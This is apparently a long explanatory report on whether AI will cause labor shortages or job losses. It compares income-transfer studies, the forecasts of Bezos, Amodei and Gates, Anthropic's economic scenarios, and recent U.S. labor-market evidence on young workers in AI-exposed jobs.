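Lottery players may not be typical, and most prizes come as a lump sum. A large American trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), tested a regular income instead. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organization, ran the trial with 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, all with household incomes below three times the federal poverty line. For three years, two nonprofits paid 1,000 of them, selected at random, $1,000 a month and the rest $50 a month.

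Participants' households had made about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised their income by 40%, close to the 43% in the example. Participants could keep the payment whether or not they worked. Yet it lowered the share with a job by only 4.1 percentage points and average working time by 1.3 hours a week. Not counting the payments, participants' own income fell by about $1,800 a year, and household income fell by about $3,200, or 28 cents for each dollar received.

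Partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. This supports Bezos's prediction better than the lottery studies do, because one partner's money led the other to work less. But both partners cut their hours only slightly, and few households gave up a whole job.

Participants used the extra time mostly for leisure. They spent no more time on childcare, and in an earlier version of the study, those without children at home cut their work by more than parents did. Their jobs were no better than before. Most of the reduction in work came from people not having a job rather than working shorter weeks, which may be because workers could not get the hours they wanted. At the start, 44% of those with jobs wanted more or fewer hours than they had, and staff whose employer does not offer a three-day week have to choose between working five days and leaving the job.

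Smaller trials have mostly found no such drop in work. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), AEI reviewed 30 randomized American trials and found that payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. Many trials paid too little, or for too short a time, to show much about whether people would give up a job. Vivalt and colleagues describe a trial with families closer to those Bezos has in mind, which gave low-income new mothers $333 a month for six years. The evaluators found no effect on whether the mothers worked, but the payments, about $4,000 a year, were too small to replace a paycheck.

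### From windfalls to lasting raises

These results suggest roughly how the second earner in the example might respond to the first earner's raise. If a fifth of the $30,000 raise goes to tax, the couple has $24,000 more to spend. The table assumes that the couple responds to this extra money as people did in each study, and that the second earner makes the entire cut in work.

| Study | Fall in household earnings per extra dollar | Cut in the second earner's $50,000 pay |
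|---|---|---|
| American lottery winners | 52 cents | 25% |
| $1,000-a-month trial | 28 cents | 13% |
| Swedish lottery winners | about 10 cents, after tax | 6% |

A 25% cut could mean one in four second earners stops working, or that all of them work about a day a week less. Hardly anyone would notice a 6% cut. The American lottery study may be the best guide for a couple with two decent paychecks, because the trial's participants were poorer and Swedes have different taxes and benefits.

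Even the American figure probably overstates how much people would cut their hours if productivity rose. Unlike a prize or cash payment, a general raise also makes the second job pay more. Cesarini and colleagues estimated from their results that a lasting raise in a person's own pay would leave hours almost unchanged, though that result comes largely from the form of their model.

A partner's raise is also less secure than a lottery prize. American courts generally treat lottery money won during a marriage as belonging to both spouses, so each can expect a share after a divorce. Sharing a partner's salary depends on that partner keeping the job and staying in the marriage. Someone might therefore reasonably quit work after a lottery win but keep working after a spouse's promotion.

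In other ways, these studies may understate how much less people would work. Few people abandon a career because of a payment that stops after three years. In the trial, the drop in work grew over time and then seemed to shrink near the end, when participants also looked for jobs more actively. A permanent raise could lead to bigger changes, especially among young people who have not yet chosen a career.

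A lottery winner is also usually the only one in the neighborhood. If everyone became richer, employers might offer shorter weeks because many applicants wanted them, and people with free time would have more friends who were also free. But everyone would be bidding for the same houses. No lottery or trial of this size can measure those effects.

### Who would stop?

Married women used to adjust their work to their husbands' pay much more than they do now. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn, two Cornell economists, found in 2007 that married women's hours became less responsive to both their own pay and their husbands' between 1980 and 2000. A wife who treats her job as a career has less reason to leave it when her husband gets a raise.

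This makes history a poor guide to how many wives would stop working. The same raise for husbands would probably keep fewer women at home today than in 1960. The lottery studies also give little reason to expect women to respond more than men. Women's response was if anything weaker in Sweden, and in the United States it was similar to men's once Golosov and colleagues adjusted for women's lower earnings.

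Second earners with low pay and small children are probably the most likely to stop working. Their jobs add least to the family's income after costs, and the American lottery results suggest that lower earners are more likely to quit than to cut their hours. The share of mothers without a bachelor's degree who are at home with a partner working full-time has already been rising. Mothers with postgraduate degrees would more often want a shorter week, if their employers allowed one. Couples in their early sixties might also use a raise to retire sooner, which would shrink the labor force but not bring back the one-paycheck family with children.

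### What the partner at home gives up

The sum for one paycheck counted only the pay that a second earner loses while at home. Leaving a job also costs money later. Suppose the $50,000 earner leaves at 35, returns at 45 and retires at 65, and that ten years away reduce later pay by 15%. Suppose too that the employer would have paid 4% of salary into a retirement account. Leaving out tax, interest and general pay growth, the costs are:

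- $300,000 in pay, after the costs of working, during the ten years at home
- $150,000 in lower pay over the next twenty years
- $20,000 in missed retirement contributions

That is $470,000, or $47,000 for each year at home instead of $30,000. The first paycheck would have to rise by 67%, not 43%, for the couple to be no worse off over their lifetimes. If pay grows 2% a year, that takes 26 years instead of 18. The cost would be lower in a job where experience matters little, and higher if AI changed the work so much during those ten years that the person had to retrain.

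The government bases a Social Security pension on a worker's average earnings over their 35 highest-paid years. Someone who works for only 30 years has five years of zero earnings in that average. Marriage offers some protection, because a spouse can claim up to half of their partner's pension if that is more than their own. After a divorce, they can do so only if the marriage lasted at least ten years.

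Health insurance creates a similar dependence. A family with one earner often gets its insurance through that person's employer, so a layoff can end the paycheck and the insurance at once. After a divorce, the partner who stayed at home usually loses that coverage. Federal law often lets them keep it for up to three years, but they may have to pay the full price, including the share the employer used to pay.

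Divorce also hurts the partner who stayed home more. While a couple stays together, both live with the lower pay that follows years at home. If they separate, they split their savings, but the one who kept working leaves with a higher salary. Courts can order support payments, though these often end after some years. Even if the first earner gets a big raise, a second job is still partly insurance against divorce and against the first earner losing work, which is the danger Amodei describes.

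### Would employers run short of workers?

Bezos expects these choices to leave employers short of staff, as in the earlier town of 100 workers where ten second earners quit and left ten posts empty. Employers usually respond to a shortage by offering more money. Suppose they raise pay by 10%. Three people return to work, and employers decide to do without the other seven posts at the higher wage, perhaps by using more AI. The shortage ends with 93 workers in 93 jobs. Workers earn more, which helps Bezos's case, but seven families have given up a paycheck instead of the ten that first wanted to.

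Higher pay may not bring many people back to work if all pay rises together. A parent at home could earn more by returning, but the partner's paycheck has also grown, so the family needs the money less. Under the logarithmic rule, these two effects cancel out. Raises draw more people back when they are limited to particular jobs. If hospitals raise nurses' pay by 20% and other employers do not, a trained nurse who is at home or selling insurance has a stronger reason to return to nursing. Employers can also attract parents by offering shifts during school hours, which may matter more to them than a raise.

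Employers would probably not want the full hundred workers anyway, because when people choose to earn less and buy less, the demand for workers falls along with the supply. If one partner in a couple earns $100,000 and the other, who earns about $71,000, stops working, the economy loses that person's work, but it also loses about $71,000 of spending and taxes. Part of that money would have gone to a daycare center, which now needs fewer staff.

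The long decline in hours supports this. Boppart and Krusell's figures imply that people in many countries now work about half as much as they did 150 years ago, yet employers have not faced a continuous shortage of staff over that time. At that pace, a company with 200 workers would lose the equivalent of about one worker a year. If productivity grew by 2% that year, the extra output would equal that of four new workers.

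If many second earners quit at once, employers could still have trouble for a few years while they raised pay, redesigned jobs and trained replacements. Some would struggle for longer because they cannot easily pay more. Public schools depend on budgets that voters and legislators set, nursing homes rely heavily on government insurance payments, and daycare centers make almost no profit. These employers also do much of the hands-on work that AI is slowest to take over.

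Outside such jobs, people choosing to leave work would more likely raise pay than leave posts empty for decades. A general shortage would last only if employers' demand for workers kept growing faster than pay and machines could adjust. That depends much less on how many parents stay at home than on whether AI creates more work for people than it takes away.

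## Why do Amodei and Gates expect lost jobs where Bezos expects a labor shortage?

Bezos, Amodei and Gates all expect AI to make new kinds of work possible. Bezos assumes people will do most of that work. Amodei and Gates think AI will do much of it, and will take over existing jobs faster than people can find new ones.

### Amodei's warnings since 2025

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI might wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years, Fortune (2025) reported. He repeated the figure in January 2026, in an essay and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) described this as a prediction that the jobs would be eliminated, but in the essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Amodei wrote that AI will "disrupt" half of them over one to five years. A job can be disrupted without being lost, as when a junior lawyer who used to draft contracts now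 checks AI's drafts. This milder forecast is much more likely to come true, and it does not by itself imply unemployment of 10% to 20%.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is mainly about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

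Amodei thinks such a system would arrive faster than earlier machines and cover more mental work. A bookkeeper who loses work to accounting software can retrain as a paralegal. But if AI learns both jobs at about the same time, retraining only moves the bookkeeper from one shrinking occupation to another. Workers also can't rely on whatever AI does badly today, because developers find its weaknesses and train it to overcome them, as Ojha notes in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

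One objection to Amodei's prediction is that companies adopt new technology slowly. Anton Korinek, who models wages and automation and now works at Anthropic, said that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). In Ojha's summary, Amodei answers that slow adoption only delays the losses. If an old insurance company keeps its thousand clerks, a new one with fifty employees and a lot of AI can undercut it, and the clerks lose their jobs when their employer fails. But insurance regulators and loyal customers could protect the old company for years, so Amodei's answer is stronger for industries that are easy to enter.

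Amodei was more cautious in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, because AI broadly reproduces human thinking. The essay gives no unemployment figure and is less specific than his 2025 forecast about how many jobs will go, but it warns of a more serious harm. Workers can recover from a few years of high unemployment, but lasting job loss would mean that many never find comparable work again. Amodei also wrote that he warns about job losses so that governments and companies can prevent them, and that Anthropic encourages its customers to do more with the staff they have.

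His position has not become much more precise since. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported on November 25 that Amodei thinks AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, without repeating his earlier figure of half. *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said in December that risks to employment could slow the introduction of AI in the United States, though he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. If fear of job losses does slow AI down, his warnings will have helped keep his original forecast from coming true.

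### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published a model of what would have to happen for Amodei's original numbers to come true. The National reported on it on September 22 in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). The one-in-five figure in the headline comes from the most extreme of three scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives no probability for any of them.

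The model divides workers into two groups. White-collar workers, about 62% of the total, include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not directly affect. The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions about 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
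| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every four that AI takes over | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ease of switching to the other group of jobs | normal | about half of normal | about a quarter of normal |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%. In the extreme scenario, that is almost half of all white-collar work. The model then gives these results for the start of 2030:

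| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| White-collar jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| White-collar pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

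Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei thought possible by 2030, and only barely. Even in the substantial scenario, in which AI matters more than the internet did, unemployment stays below 5%. His 2025 forecast therefore holds only if AI improves quickly, employers adopt it quickly, it works mostly without people, and it creates no new tasks for office workers.

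The extreme scenario also includes a labor shortage like the one Bezos expects. Construction companies and restaurants want more staff than they can get, so they pay a third more than they would have without AI. Office workers can't fill the gap quickly because changing occupations is hard. In normal times, when unemployed managers and professionals find work, only about 10% of them find it outside white-collar jobs, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Employers could therefore be short of electricians while a fifth of the country's office jobs disappear.

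The extreme scenario could be too mild because the model leaves out advanced robots, which could compete for the jobs that absorb office workers. It also leaves out how layoffs spread, as when people who have lost their pay stop eating out and restaurants let waiters go. But the model also omits the jobs that the data center boom creates, which could make the scenario too severe. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists who read a draft regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing.

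The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August. With the typical answers as inputs, the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. The median respondent expected that a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

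### Why Gates thinks this time is different

Gates became much more alarmed over the course of a year. In August 2025, he still said that experts disagreed about whether AI would match human workers in a year or two or in about ten years, according to Fortune. In January 2026, he named job market disruption and use by people who want to do harm as the two main dangers of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. He told The New York Times in August that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had stunned him this year because it was, in a meaningful sense, better than he is at the subject he knows best.

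Gates argues in his August essay that earlier technologies created new jobs because people still had to do the thinking. When tractors replaced farmhands, the farmhands' children could work in offices, and the change took generations. AI can do office work too. Gates told The New York Times, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, that AI will spread across the whole economy, so industries will have little room to take in workers from one another. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), the essay predicts "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment unless governments intervene. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) adds that he does not think retraining will be enough.

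In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the essay, Gates puts sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first jobs affected, with loan assessment, data analysis and patient triage later. He expects robots to begin competing for some physical work, such as construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. That would undermine the way out that Anthropic's model gives office workers, because those who retrained for construction would have to compete with robots.

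He compares the danger with the Great Depression, when unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, though he does not forecast that AI will push it that high. He argues that jobs came back after the Depression once people started spending and investing again, but that a job AI does more cheaply will not return even when the economy is strong. He expects most of the new jobs to need skills that take many years to learn, so they would be little help to a 55-year-old who has just lost a job.

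Gates makes an exception for programming that favors Bezos's view. He thinks customers will order more software as it gets cheaper, so programming will lose fewer jobs than other fields, as long as people remain better than AI at tasks such as design.

### Will endless wants create enough jobs?

Bezos's argument at VivaTech about endless wants, as Gioino reported it, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He expects AI to lower several barriers, including the cost of starting something. Suppose an inventor needs $500,000 to pay engineers, programmers and a lawyer before finding out whether a new wheelchair will sell. If AI cuts that to $50,000, many more inventors can afford to try, and those who succeed will need people to build, sell and repair wheelchairs.

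Whether cheaper work means more jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Suppose AI lets a web designer work twice as fast and the price of a website halves. If customers order three times as many websites, there is work for 50% more designers, but if they order only 40% more, there is work for 30% fewer. The labor shortage Bezos expects would require orders to more than double whenever the price halves. Korinek and colleagues assume that orders rise by only about 41%, but note that some published estimates are above doubling and others below. Some economists who reviewed their model doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

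Even if the designers lose work, the money that customers save on websites can create jobs elsewhere, as in the earlier insurance company example. But a web designer may not be able or willing to become a cook, and the new job may pay less.

A harder problem for Bezos's prediction is that the new businesses can use AI too. Amodei agrees that AI will help people start companies. He has predicted that one person will build a company worth a billion dollars, and he writes that small teams already run businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue. But such companies employ very few people. If a new company brings in $200 million a year with five people, an older company that needs one employee for every $250,000 of sales would employ 800 to bring in the same amount. The founders will spend or invest their profits, which creates some work elsewhere, but the new company itself does little to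 relieve unemployment.

If every task needed only a tenth of the workers, as in Bezos's June example, the economy would have to produce ten times as much to keep everyone working today's hours. That would take 78 years at 3% annual growth, or about 13 years at 20%, the top of Amodei's range. So Bezos's prediction of a labor shortage is most believable if AI removes work slowly, or if growth is as fast as Amodei expects.

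Employers hire only to meet wants that customers can pay for, even though people's wants may well be endless. A laid-off clerk who still wants a bigger kitchen can't pay a builder for it. If most of the income from AI goes to shareholders, the number of jobs will depend partly on what shareholders want and whether they want people or machines to provide it.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have another reason to expect work for people, even if AI becomes better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because typing takes time away from surgery. The assistant has a comparative advantage in typing, which means the assistant gives up less other work to do it.

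The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $500 in drug research or complete ten tax returns, while an accountant takes an hour to complete one. If there is enough research to keep every computer busy, each hour of computing spent on tax returns gives up $500, or $50 per return. An accountant who charges $40 a return is cheaper, despite being ten times slower.

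The writer Noah Smith made this argument in his newsletter, Noahpinion. One reader pointed out that it works even if no new kinds of jobs appear, since people can keep doing old ones while the computers do something more valuable. But it depends on computing staying scarce, and another reader objected that AI will probably become much cheaper as demand grows, as microchips and solar panels did. If companies build so many data centers that another hour of computing would earn only $5 elsewhere, AI can complete a tax return for 50 cents. The accountant would still have a comparative advantage, but would have to work for 50 cents an hour to compete. That is below the legal minimum wage, so the accountant would be out of work.

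Comparative advantage is therefore a good argument that people will still have useful work, but it offers only weak support for the idea that a family could live on the pay. The scarcity of chips and electricity favors human workers for now, and Amodei and Gates worry about what will happen when chips and electricity are no longer scarce.

### The tasks AI cannot do

The best argument against large job losses in the next few years comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a coauthor of the three scenarios. He wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The two disagree less than the headline suggests, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was forecasting.

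McCrory's explanation is that every job still contains something AI cannot do, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). Anthropic found no occupation on the US government's list in which people use its AI, Claude, for every task. The remaining tasks include coordinating people, meeting them face to face and handling physical things. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks, because they limit how much the whole job can speed up.

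When AI does part of a job, the person who does the rest can become more valuable. Suppose a legal case takes a lawyer eight hours, six for reading and drafting and two for advising the client. If AI does the reading and drafting, the lawyer can handle four cases in those eight hours. Only the advice still needs a lawyer, and clients may pay more for it. The number of lawyers falls only if clients bring fewer than four times as many cases as before.

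This protection ends abruptly, however. If AI learns to do one of the remaining two hours of work, the lawyer can handle eight cases a day and may earn even more. If it then learns to do the last hour, and the law allows it to advise clients alone, nobody needs the lawyer. Pay in an occupation could therefore keep rising until the jobs disappear, so high pay is poor evidence that a job will last. McCrory limited his judgment to 12 months. He said he would watch whether unemployment rises faster in exposed jobs than in others, and whether human expertise starts to matter less as AI works more independently.

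It also matters which part of the job AI takes first. Korinek and colleagues cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this point. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the job that remains needs more judgment and pays better. The pay falls if AI takes over the judgment instead, because almost anyone can do the data entry.

Bottlenecks help experienced workers more than beginners. McCrory also found that users who get more complex work from Claude tend to show more expertise in their instructions. A senior lawyer can direct AI and spot its mistakes, a skill that junior lawyers used to learn by doing the reading and drafting that AI now does. This fits Amodei's focus on entry-level jobs. It could also leave companies short of experienced people when today's seniors retire with few juniors to replace them, though that would do little to reassure graduates looking for a first job.

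### How fast workers would have to move

The historical record supports Bezos on the number of jobs. The move out of farming since 1870 did not lead to permanent mass unemployment. According to Gioino, Bezos emphasized that past industrial revolutions had always created more jobs. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the creation of new tasks has lagged behind automation since the late 1980s.

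The change Amodei forecasts is faster than the one in the farm example. Farming's share of jobs fell by about a third of a percentage point a year. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, white-collar jobs shrink by about 0.7% of the total workforce each year, roughly twice as fast. In the extreme scenario, they shrink by almost 4% a year, about twelve times as fast as farming did. A farming family could adapt over generations, with the parents staying on the land while the children found work in town, but a 40-year-old claims adjuster would have to change occupation within a few years, along with millions of others.

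Amodei argues that AI has moved at that speed. Four years before his June essay, AI could barely write a coherent line of code, and it now writes most of the code at major AI companies. That shows how quickly a technology can take over tasks, but hospitals and courts will probably take longer, because programming is the field AI's makers know best and can change most easily.

History is also an uncertain guide to who will do the new tasks. After tractors and looms arrived, people did the new work because no machine could think. Economists do not know whether the same will happen with AI. *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides from March (Autor, 2026), lists as open questions how many new tasks will appear, how quickly, and what skills they will need. Bezos expects the long record of job creation to continue, while Amodei and Gates think the reason for that record no longer holds. The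 evidence cannot yet settle this, but Amodei and Gates's argument grows stronger as AI learns to do more tasks without people.

### Two ways to end up with one paycheck

Amodei can imagine people living well with much less work, as Bezos does with his three-day week and Gates with his two-day week. He writes that people could have deep purpose in their lives even if AI were better than everyone at everything, though he thinks society may find it harder to provide purpose than income.

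A two-day week and mass unemployment can involve the same amount of work. Suppose a company's 100 employees work 500 days a week in total, five days each, and AI reduces the need to 200. The company can keep everyone for two days a week, or keep 40 people full-time and dismiss 60. The second option is often cheaper, because the company trains and insures 40 people instead of 100. The two-day workers could keep their standard of living only if they earned 2.5 times as much per hour, which would take 46 years with pay growing at 2% a year.

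The couple in the earlier example, who earn $70,000 and $50,000, could also end up on one paycheck in either of these ways. Today they have $100,000 to spend after the $20,000 cost of the second job. The table compares Bezos's route with three versions of Anthropic's extreme scenario. In that scenario, between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, white-collar pay falls about 6% after inflation, while other workers' pay rises about 42%.

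| How the couple loses a paycheck | The paycheck that remains |
|---|---|
| Both get a 43% raise, and the second earner chooses to stop | $100,000 |
| The $50,000 office worker loses the job; the $70,000 partner is an electrician | $99,000 |
| The $50,000 office worker loses the job; the $70,000 partner also works in an office | $66,000 |
| The $70,000 office worker loses the job; the $50,000 partner is an electrician | $71,000 |

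The family in the second row can live about as well as before. It lives on one paycheck, as Bezos predicts, but because of the layoffs Amodei fears rather than by choice. The couples in the last two rows have about 30% less to spend than now. Couples who both work in offices face the greatest risk. With white-collar unemployment at 17.9%, at least one partner would be out of work in about a third of these couples, compared with 6% in normal times, assuming each partner's risk is independent of the other's.

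A survey that only counted earners would put all four couples in the same category, but their situations would differ if the partner at home wanted a job again. In a labor shortage, employers would compete to hire that person, so the couple could reverse the decision to stop working. After mass layoffs, the same person would be competing with millions of others for a job, and the couple would depend on one paycheck even if they wanted two.

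## What has AI done to jobs so far?

By late 2026, AI had caused neither the general labor shortage that Bezos predicts nor the mass unemployment that Amodei has warned about. If it has hurt any workers, they are most likely people in their early twenties, because employers are hiring fewer of them for work that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

### The latest figures

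Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The table compares this and other recent figures with what one would expect in a labor shortage and in mass displacement. The rates for openings, layoffs and quits come from Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), and the graduate figures from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

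| Measure | Latest | Earlier | In a labor shortage | In mass displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November) | 4.5% a year before | Low or falling | Rises sharply |
| Job openings, as a share of all posts | 4.6% (October) | 4.0% in December 2025 | Rise sharply | Fall |
| Workers laid off in a month | 1.0% (October) | 1.0% in September | Few | Many |
| Workers who quit in a month | 2.1% (October) | Slightly more in September | Rise | Fall |
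| Adults in the labor force | 61.8% (November) | 62.5% a year before | Fall if people choose to leave | Fall if people give up looking |
| Hourly pay after inflation | Down about 0.7% over the year | | Rises | Falls |
| Unemployment of recent graduates | 5.2% (third quarter) | 3.6% in March 2019 | Falls | Rises |

Low unemployment and few layoffs rule out mass displacement for now. There are only weak signs of a labor shortage. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). About 7.1 million people were unemployed that month, so there was slightly more than one opening for each of them. But the openings rate was far below the 7.5% of March 2022, when employers struggled to hire.

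Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics comes closest to seeing a labor shortage. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes his view that few idle people are left to hire and that demand for workers is pressing against a shrinking labor force. Employers short of workers would normally bid up pay, but hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. The broader measure of pay used earlier, which includes benefits, rose slightly faster than prices in the year to the third quarter.

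Employers are mostly keeping their staff but hiring few new people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Unemployment among recent graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree) is at its lowest in more than a year but still well above its pre-pandemic level. Among these graduates, 42.5% work in jobs that do not usually require a degree, though the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which compiles these figures, cautions that such jobs are not always badly paid.

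Older graduates are doing much better. Unemployment among people aged 25 or over with a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year. These are the people whose work AI does best, so if it were displacing workers widely, their unemployment rate should have risen.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later.

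The three economists divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed groups therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

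Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and his coauthors see no widespread displacement.

Firms cut these junior jobs by hiring less, not by dismissing more people. A company that normally hires ten junior analysts a year to replace those it promotes can shrink the team by hiring five. AI has hardly affected base pay.

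The researchers also used records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to it, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This may be because AI is better at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and manuals, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new accountant knows the tax rules, while an experienced one also knows which clients tend to forget to mention a second property.

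Differences in education are the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. In a separate comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college, the gap shrank to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something that hurts young graduates across occupations could explain a large part of the gap. But exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

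Some of the differences between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI began before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists write that they cannot yet say for certain whether AI is the cause.

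### Studies that find no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, looks at the whole workforce and finds little effect from AI. It tracks how fast the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, changes. If office jobs fell from 30% to 25% of all jobs and jobs in care and construction made up the difference, the mix would have shifted by five percentage points.

In June 2026, the lab found that AI's effect looked somewhat sharper than the early effects of computers or the internet, but that AI use was not linked to changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's October 14 analysis still found no clear effect on employment.

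These results are consistent with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs in November 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs would be at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would barely change the national mix of jobs even if AI caused all of it.

The payroll study is harder to reconcile with *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to see whether this summer's graduates had unusual trouble finding work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 always jumps in June, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no significant rise in this group's unemployment, either by itself or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates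 who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure did not rise significantly either.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and becomes a teacher is missing from the count of workers in exposed jobs but is not unemployed. The household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. But if AI had left large numbers of young people without any work, Fairlie and Wu should have found some sign of it.

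### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Interest rates were one of several things that changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months earlier. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which can lead companies to postpone new projects and the hiring for them. A study that only compares employment before and after 2022 cannot separate the effect of higher rates from that of AI. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors therefore adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which left the 18-point gap almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

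Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible cause. Suppose a software company with 100 employees usually adds five a year, but hires 25 in 2021 because it expects the boom in online business to last. Even if AI had no effect, it could then hire nobody for four years and end up the same size as if it had kept adding five a year.

This makes it hard to interpret a widely reported estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US produced the estimate by extending the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and comparing it with actual employment. The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. Actual white-collar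 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rate for graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic to 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, so they may prefer to hire people with experience. In the payroll study, however, adjusting for remote work only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15. Remote work could explain why young graduates as a group are worse off than before the pandemic, but it is a poor explanation for why those in exposed jobs have fallen so far behind.

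The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that the main problem is low hiring across all industries, including those that employ few young graduates. It also notes that the information sector, where many people expect AI to have the most effect, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. A general hiring slump would hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others, because more of their workers start after college and so depend on employers hiring people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accept this, but found that firms had cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than a general slump would explain.

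### Measuring exposure to AI

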